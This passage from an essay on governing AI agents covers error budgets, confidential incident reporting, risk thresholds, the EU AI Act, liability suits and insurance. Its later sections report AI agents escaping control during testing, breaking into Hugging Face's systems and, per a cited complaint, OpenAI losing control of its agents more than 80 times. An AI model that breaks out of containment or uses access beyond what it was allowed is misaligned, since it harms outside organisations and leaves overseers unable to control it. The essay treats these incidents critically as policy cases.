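The railways provide the best evidence that this happens in practice. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks, ranked its units in safety league tables and tied contractors' terms to the number of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker off the job for more than three days. The reported accident rate fell, and directors believed that better equipment and the league tables had made the work safer. In April 2010 the rail regulator noticed that the company was reporting only about one lost-time injury for every major injury, such as a broken bone, even though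 lesser injuries should be more common.

The *Independent review of RIDDOR reporting by Network Rail and its contractors* (2011), by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, estimated that 500 to 600 lost-time injuries had gone unreported in five years, or 37% to 42% of all such injuries in the two parts of the company it concentrated on. RSSB concluded that most omissions were deliberate and that people feared the consequences of reporting. It did not find that bonuses were a significant driver. The estimate assumes a true ratio of about three lost-time injuries to each major one, so the exact number is uncertain, but interviews and a confidential telephone line supported the general finding.

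RSSB blamed the combination of targets and the company's culture, and thought targets can work where people treat a missed one as a chance to learn. American evidence is also mixed. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), from the US Congress's audit office, reported that experts suspected that rewards for low injury rates discouraged reporting. But only two studies had tested whether safety incentives affect reporting, and neither found an effect. A count can also be badly wrong even when nobody conceals anything. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the US health department's inspector general, hospitals often missed harm because they defined it too narrowly. A port would likewise fail to count ten-minute lock-outs if its staff regarded them as normal.

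Aviation has a partial answer. In December 1974 an airliner flying to Dulles airport, near Washington, crashed into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but it had no way to warn other airlines. In April 1976 NASA and the FAA started a confidential scheme for such reports. NASA, which cannot punish anybody, receives the reports, and the FAA offers to waive sanctions for people who file them. According to NASA's *CALLBACK*, the scheme receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

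These figures show that people will report mistakes in large numbers when it is safe. They do not give an error rate, because reporting is voluntary and a rise may reflect more trust rather than more danger. A confidential scheme therefore cannot replace the count that triggers a stop, but it can find hazards that the count misses. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy, protected reporting channels like these for AI deployments.

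The port could keep its error budgets separate from confidential reporting. It would measure errors for the budgets through logs and unannounced audits, so that stopping the agent would rarely depend on someone admitting a mistake. Near misses that staff report in confidence would not count against the budget. If a report reveals actual harm, the port would still stop the agent but would not punish the person who reported it. Such protection can coexist with legal duties to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to EU aviation rules that combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identities from reports, and protect the people who make them.

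Confidentiality is harder with 30 haulage firms than with thousands of pilots, because a detailed account would often identify the firm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests replacing the narrative with categories broad enough to contain many reports each. The serious drawback is that broad categories omit the details that make a warning useful. The crew that avoided the mountain had a detailed warning about a particular approach, and an entry under "communication error" would not have helped them. A trusted body could preserve more of the detail by reading the full account and writing its own warning.

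A regulator can also repeat the check that exposed Network Rail. If most firms find dozens of harmless misconfigurations for each harmful one, but one firm reports equal numbers, that firm is probably not looking for the harmless ones or not reporting them.

### Whether a target of zero is more honest

Google says that insisting a service meet its targets 100% of the time is unrealistic and undesirable. But according to a USENIX article, some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, now have "error budgets of zero". The two positions are compatible because leaking an address is irreversible, unlike a page failing to load, which the user can fix by reloading.

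A target of zero is morally appealing when the victims never agreed to the risk. An allowance of three wrong deletions a year sounds like permission to delete three people's records. A zero target is also useful in practice, because every event leads to an investigation and nobody can dismiss one as within budget.

As a prediction, though, zero is usually false. It is nearly true only where a hard limit makes the action impossible, and even then someone may set the limit wrongly. Wherever the agent can still do harm, the operator has accepted some frequency of it, and the operator's spending on prevention suggests how often. Suppose a second copy of the port's booking records would cost $200,000 a year and prevent a permanent loss that engineers expect once in 20 years. If the port doesn't buy the copy, it has accepted that loss once in 20 years, even if its policy is zero.

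A target of zero, published alone, can also increase concealment, because the first honest report breaks the target. The port can avoid this by using zero only as a rule for its response, so that any serious event stops the agents, and by also publishing how often it has planned for such events. If it publishes only the zero, the shops inland cannot find out whether the port has planned for one serious event in a century or one in 20 years.

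## Who sets the limit and who enforces it

A port that publishes how often it expects serious events still chooses that frequency itself, although hauliers and shops bear much of the loss. A regulator could instead set one limit for every deployer, or impose general duties and let each deployer propose its own limit. Alternatively, the law can leave the error rate to deployers and make them pay for the harm they cause. It can also require deployers to buy insurance or provide collateral in advance, so that victims can collect even if the deployer goes bankrupt.

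| Arrangement | Information needed | If the deployer cannot pay | Outsiders' say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator sets a number | The regulator must estimate the harm and the cost of preventing it, then check each deployer's error rate | The limit still applies, but victims of a permitted failure may get nothing | Consultation before the regulator decides |
| Deployer proposes a number | The deployer estimates its own risk, and the regulator must be able to check the estimate | As above | None, unless the regulator publishes the proposal and invites comments |
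| Liability | The deployer must foresee the harm, and victims must prove its cause afterwards | Victims bear the rest of the loss | Claims in court after the harm |
| Insurance or collateral | The insurer must estimate how often agents fail and what each failure costs | The insurer or fund pays up to its limit | Claims on the policy or fund, if its terms cover outsiders |

### Regulation compared with liability

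The economist Steven Shavell compared liability with regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Liability influences a firm through the prospect of paying damages after an accident, while regulation applies before any harm occurs. Shavell gives two reasons to prefer liability. Firms usually know more than a regulator about the benefits of their activity and the cost of making it safer. Courts also cost less to run, because they deal only with cases in which harm has occurred, while a regulator has to supervise careful firms too. The reasons to prefer regulation are that a firm may have too little money to pay for the harm it causes, and that it may never be sued, for example because victims cannot tell who was responsible.

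Suppose a haulage firm with $2 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of locking out the port's other users, who would lose $20 million. The other users' expected loss is $200,000 a year. The firm can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $20,000 a year. A second filter that would prevent the lock-out costs $50,000 a year, which is a quarter of the other users' expected loss but more than the firm's, so the firm would lose money by buying it.

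The argument that firms know their risks better than a regulator does is also weaker for agents than for most activities. The clinic knows its appointments, but not how its bot behaves with a wrong permission or what the developer changed in the latest model. A regulator that collected incident reports from thousands of deployers could know more about rare failures than any single deployer. Shavell concluded that controlling risk well requires both liability and regulation, and that the right mix depends on which of these problems is most serious.

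### The case for and against a numerical limit

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) discuss whether regulators should set numerical limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, which makes it a kind of harm limit. For example, a threshold might prohibit a new system from raising the probability of a cyberattack that causes a certain amount of damage by more than a stated number of percentage points.

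The main argument for such thresholds is that they apply directly to the harm to outsiders. A company that limits something easier to measure, such as the computing power used in training, may restrict harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Thresholds in a common unit also help a company divide its safety spending sensibly between dangers. Because the company or regulator sets the threshold before anyone estimates the risk, the company can't decide afterwards that a high estimate is acceptable. A threshold also leaves the company free to find the cheapest way to meet it, so the rule doesn't keep requiring precautions that have become outdated.

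The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Few incidents have occurred, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about possible attackers and society's weak points. A general-purpose system also has many effects, and a regulator has to say which ones count.

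A numerical limit also gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. A company that would have to delay a product if it estimated 2% has a reason to arrive at 0.9%, and the uncertainty makes either figure easy to defend. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and give each of them only one step of the calculation. At the port, one assessor could estimate the misconfiguration rate, another the conditional harm rate and a third the share of floods that pass the filter. None of them would know what answer would bring the product below the limit. The regulator would still have to check that the steps fit together, because separate assessors can easily overlook failures that occur together.

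The last objection is that setting the number means making difficult value judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life. Most regulators seem to have avoided this by copying limits from other industries. Among those that have not, the acceptable yearly frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. But refusing to set a number does not avoid these judgements because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies already make them implicitly each time they release a system.

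The choice of baseline can also undermine a limit. If AI adds to an existing danger, it makes sense to limit the increase. But a company might count its competitors' systems as part of the baseline and conclude that its own release changes little because the others are reckless anyway. If each of the 30 firms at the port did this, each could report a negligible contribution even though the timetable fails every month.

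Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds, but that risk estimates are not yet good enough for a threshold to decide the matter by itself. Exceeding a threshold could instead require a company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. This would suit a port whose estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten. An estimate of five misconfigured runs per million against a limit of 3.3 would trigger an inspection, and the regulator could reserve the power to stop the agents for cases where the inspectors find something wrong.

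### What developers use instead

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by estimated risk, by a model's capabilities or in other ways. Most of the published policies use capability thresholds, which specify an ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, and the safeguards a developer must add before a model gains that ability.

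*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several judged risk relative to their competitors, which is another case of the baseline problem.

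These scores measure written promises, so a company's practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues also allow that low scores may be natural in a young field. But a policy that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so closing much of the gap does not require new science. The following year, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that emerging safety practices are often inconsistent with established risk management and may even undermine it.

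Developers have a good reason to prefer capability thresholds: they can test before release whether a model gives useful help with a weapon. The probability of an attack is much harder to establish, because it also depends on how many people want to use the weapon, what skills and materials they have, and how well society is prepared, and there is almost no record of such attacks to learn from. Suppose a developer will accept an increase of 0.01 percentage points in the yearly probability of an attack, and its experts' estimates of the increase range from 0.001 to 1. The developer cannot tell whether it meets the limit, and could get either answer by choosing its experts. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues also recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them, because otherwise nobody can say how much risk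 a capability threshold allows.

This defence is much weaker for misconfiguration, because auditors can count wrong settings and a deployer can measure the conditional harm rate in isolated trials. A capability threshold would also be unsuitable, because every calendar bot can delete appointments, and the danger to patients depends on the bot's permissions and on who checks its work.

### Laws that leave the number open

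The EU AI Act requires risk management for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but gives no figure. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, makes this judgement first, and public authorities can challenge it later. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses.

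For the clinic, this arrangement would have the bot's supplier judge the risk. That is the wrong party, because the office manager chooses the bot's permissions and the patients lose their appointments if it goes wrong. A bot that only moves appointments would probably not count as high-risk anyway.

The Act separately requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to track, document and report serious incidents. These reports will help regulators learn how agents fail, but regulators cannot calculate a misconfiguration rate from them, because the reports leave out misconfigurations that caused no harm and runs that went well.

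Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety policies to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office can then check a developer's conduct against the developer's own thresholds, but it has little to check against if the policy commits the developer only to acting "as appropriate".

The first serious test of the Act may come from the testing incidents of summer 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. On the record, a spokesperson said only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has had enforcement powers over these developers since 2 August and can fine a company up to 3%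 of its yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. A fine that size can get a large company's attention, but the money does not go to the organisations that its agents broke into.

The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Other lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If these lawyers are right, the Act does not cover tests in which developers deliberately switch off safeguards, although a wrong connection in such a test can harm outsiders as much as one in a customer's office.

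California's SB 53 does cover internal use. According to Stelling and colleagues, it requires large developers to publish their safety policies, including for models they run internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own policy. What counts as a violation is legally unclear. Such a law can discourage developers from making the specific commitments that outsiders need. If a developer promises no more than one escape in 100,000 test runs, a second escape is a provable violation, but if it promises only "appropriate" containment, the state has to argue about what the word means. The legislature could remove the advantage of vague promises by requiring every policy to contain a numerical limit, even if each developer chooses its own. The American market access rule similarly requires brokers to have caps but lets them choose the level.

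At the federal level, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework advises companies to define "risk tolerances", but Koessler and colleagues found that it gives little guidance on how to do so. A 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, came closer to addressing misconfiguration when it told brokers in its 2026 oversight report to watch for agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority".

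Some governments have also written guidance specifically for agents. Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's access and powers before deployment and to make particular people accountable for the agent. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is similar. Both documents help a careful deployer decide how to configure an agent, but neither sets an acceptable rate of misconfiguration.

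### Suing over an agent's actions

Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the first prominent attempt to use this law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal non-profit, claims that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

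*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST as saying that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Economists who want the deployer to bear the whole loss would welcome that position. But the law removes only one defence, and claimants still have to connect their loss to a particular company. OpenAI may also argue that the wrong party is suing, because the law covers harm "to the plaintiff" and LASST is not the company that the agents attacked.

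California's attorney general brought a separate case on 16 November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. It also objects that governments, businesses and ordinary users have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. A count of successful break-ins would not include this cost to outsiders. According to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer faces.

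The complaint also shows how much a regulator depends on the company for information. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But according to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents.

The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe $200,000, which is trivial for a company of its size. If it counted each of a million misled users, the total would be $2.5 billion. Neither sum closely reflects the harm to Hugging Face, so the penalties would not give OpenAI the incentive that full liability is supposed to create.

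The injunction could matter more, because a court can order a company to change how it tests its models. A judge would then in effect be regulating a single company. OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit here, since its competitors would not have to follow the order. A general rule would apply to every company, and outsiders could comment on it before another attack.

### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

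A deployer may have no money to pay a victim who wins in court. One solution is to collect the money in advance. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating users when the agents fail. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that the researchers come from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and two smaller companies.

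The standard treats two kinds of job differently. If a user hires an agent to write a report, the user risks little more than the fee. The fee goes into escrow, an account that neither side controls, and the agent's provider receives it only after somebody has verified the work. If the agent needs the user's own money, for example to exchange $10,000 for Canadian dollars, the user may lose it before anyone can check the result. The provider may then have to post collateral before the agent can access the money. For a premium, an underwriter assesses the job and promises to reimburse the user if the agent fails. Users can also go ahead without this protection.

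In the researchers' simplified simulation, underwriting substantially reduced users' losses, but stricter terms made business harder for providers, and looser terms put the underwriter's solvency at risk. The researchers can't determine the right balance from the simulation because they still need measurements of how often real agents fail. They see accurate pricing of that risk as the main obstacle.

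Suppose a failed currency exchange loses the whole $10,000, and the underwriter bases the premium on the highest failure rate consistent with the agent's record. After 300 jobs without a failure, that rate is 1% by the rule of three, so the premium is $100. After 3,000, the rate is 0.1% and the premium falls to $10. The provider therefore gains by keeping a good record and sharing it. Under the other arrangements, a deployer often gains by not measuring its errors.

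However, the standard protects the user, who has agreed to the job and can refuse it. A haulier locked out by another firm's agent has made no such agreement. A port could extend the idea by requiring each firm to post collateral and using it to compensate any haulier who loses a slot, with the timetable's records as proof. This would work only for financially compensable losses that software can verify.

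Collateral is also expensive. If the haulage firm had to post the full $20 million that a lock-out might cost, and could otherwise earn 5% on it, the collateral would cost $1 million a year to cover an expected loss of $200,000. A firm with $2 million in assets could not post it. A regulator might welcome keeping such a firm out, since it could not pay for the harm either, but the rule would exclude careful small firms along with careless ones.

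### Whether insurers will cover agents

Insurance ties up less money, because one reserve can cover many firms that are unlikely to fail in the same year. An insurer could cover the haulage firm's $20 million lock-out for $200,000 a year plus expenses. If the insurer can check that the firm has bought the second filter, it can cut most of that premium, which gives the firm a reason to spend $50,000 on the filter. If the insurer can't check, the firm pays the same premium either way and has no reason to buy the filter.

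Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their study because it does not itself reduce harm. This is true of insurance, which reduces harm only if the insurer's prices or conditions change what the deployer does.

The firm also has little reason to buy the insurance voluntarily. It can never lose more than its $2 million, so it would be paying $200,000 a year to avoid an expected loss of $20,000. A regulator who relies on insurers to protect outsiders therefore has to make the insurance compulsory, as most countries do for cars, and set a minimum amount of cover.

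Insurers may not want to cover agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that most of the risk from agents falls under "silent" cover, meaning existing cyber and liability policies that insurers did not design or price for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a different survey, only one business in five said it had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but the comparison suggests that some insurers are charging too little.

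If an insurance policy does not mention AI, the insurer may still refuse to pay for harm an agent causes. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that insurers have no common standard, so claims, including those of third parties, may end in disputes. Policies against hacking are a particular problem. Insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack, and Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) describes how agents have raised new questions about when to pay. For example, if a firm's own agent uses a valid password to wipe a partner's records, this may not count as a hack because nobody broke in.

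In August 2026 Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reported that some insurers were moving towards excluding AI explicitly. In October John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle has an interest, since brokers earn money by arranging cover, but his concern is reasonable. If a clinic's policy excludes losses "arising out of" AI, and a receptionist sends a patient home after misreading a calendar that the clinic's AI agent had rearranged, the clinic and its insurer could each argue their side on whether the exclusion applies. By December Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expected disputes over the new wording.

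Exclusions are a rational response to common-cause failures. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance a year of a misconfigured bot that costs patients $1 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects claims of $10 million a year, and claims exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the clinics use the same template, so they all fail together, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces a 1% chance each year of $1 billion in claims and a 99% chance of none. An insurer that charges each clinic $10,000 a year can look profitable for decades and then be unable to pay the patients' claims.

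*Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer businesses explicit cover worth billions by 2030 if the industry works together to make agents more insurable. As evidence of demand, it cites the over 90% of business leaders who say they want insurance designed for frontier AI. But demand does not solve the problem of shared failures, and these customers mainly want cover for their own losses rather than for harm to third parties.

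A regulator can make the risk easier to insure by limiting the worst case. If the supplier of the clinics' template had to release it to 20 clinics at a time and wait long enough between batches to find mistakes, a faulty version would cost the insurer about $20 million instead of $1 billion. The insurer could then offer compulsory cover at a price close to the expected loss and still have enough money to pay patients' claims.
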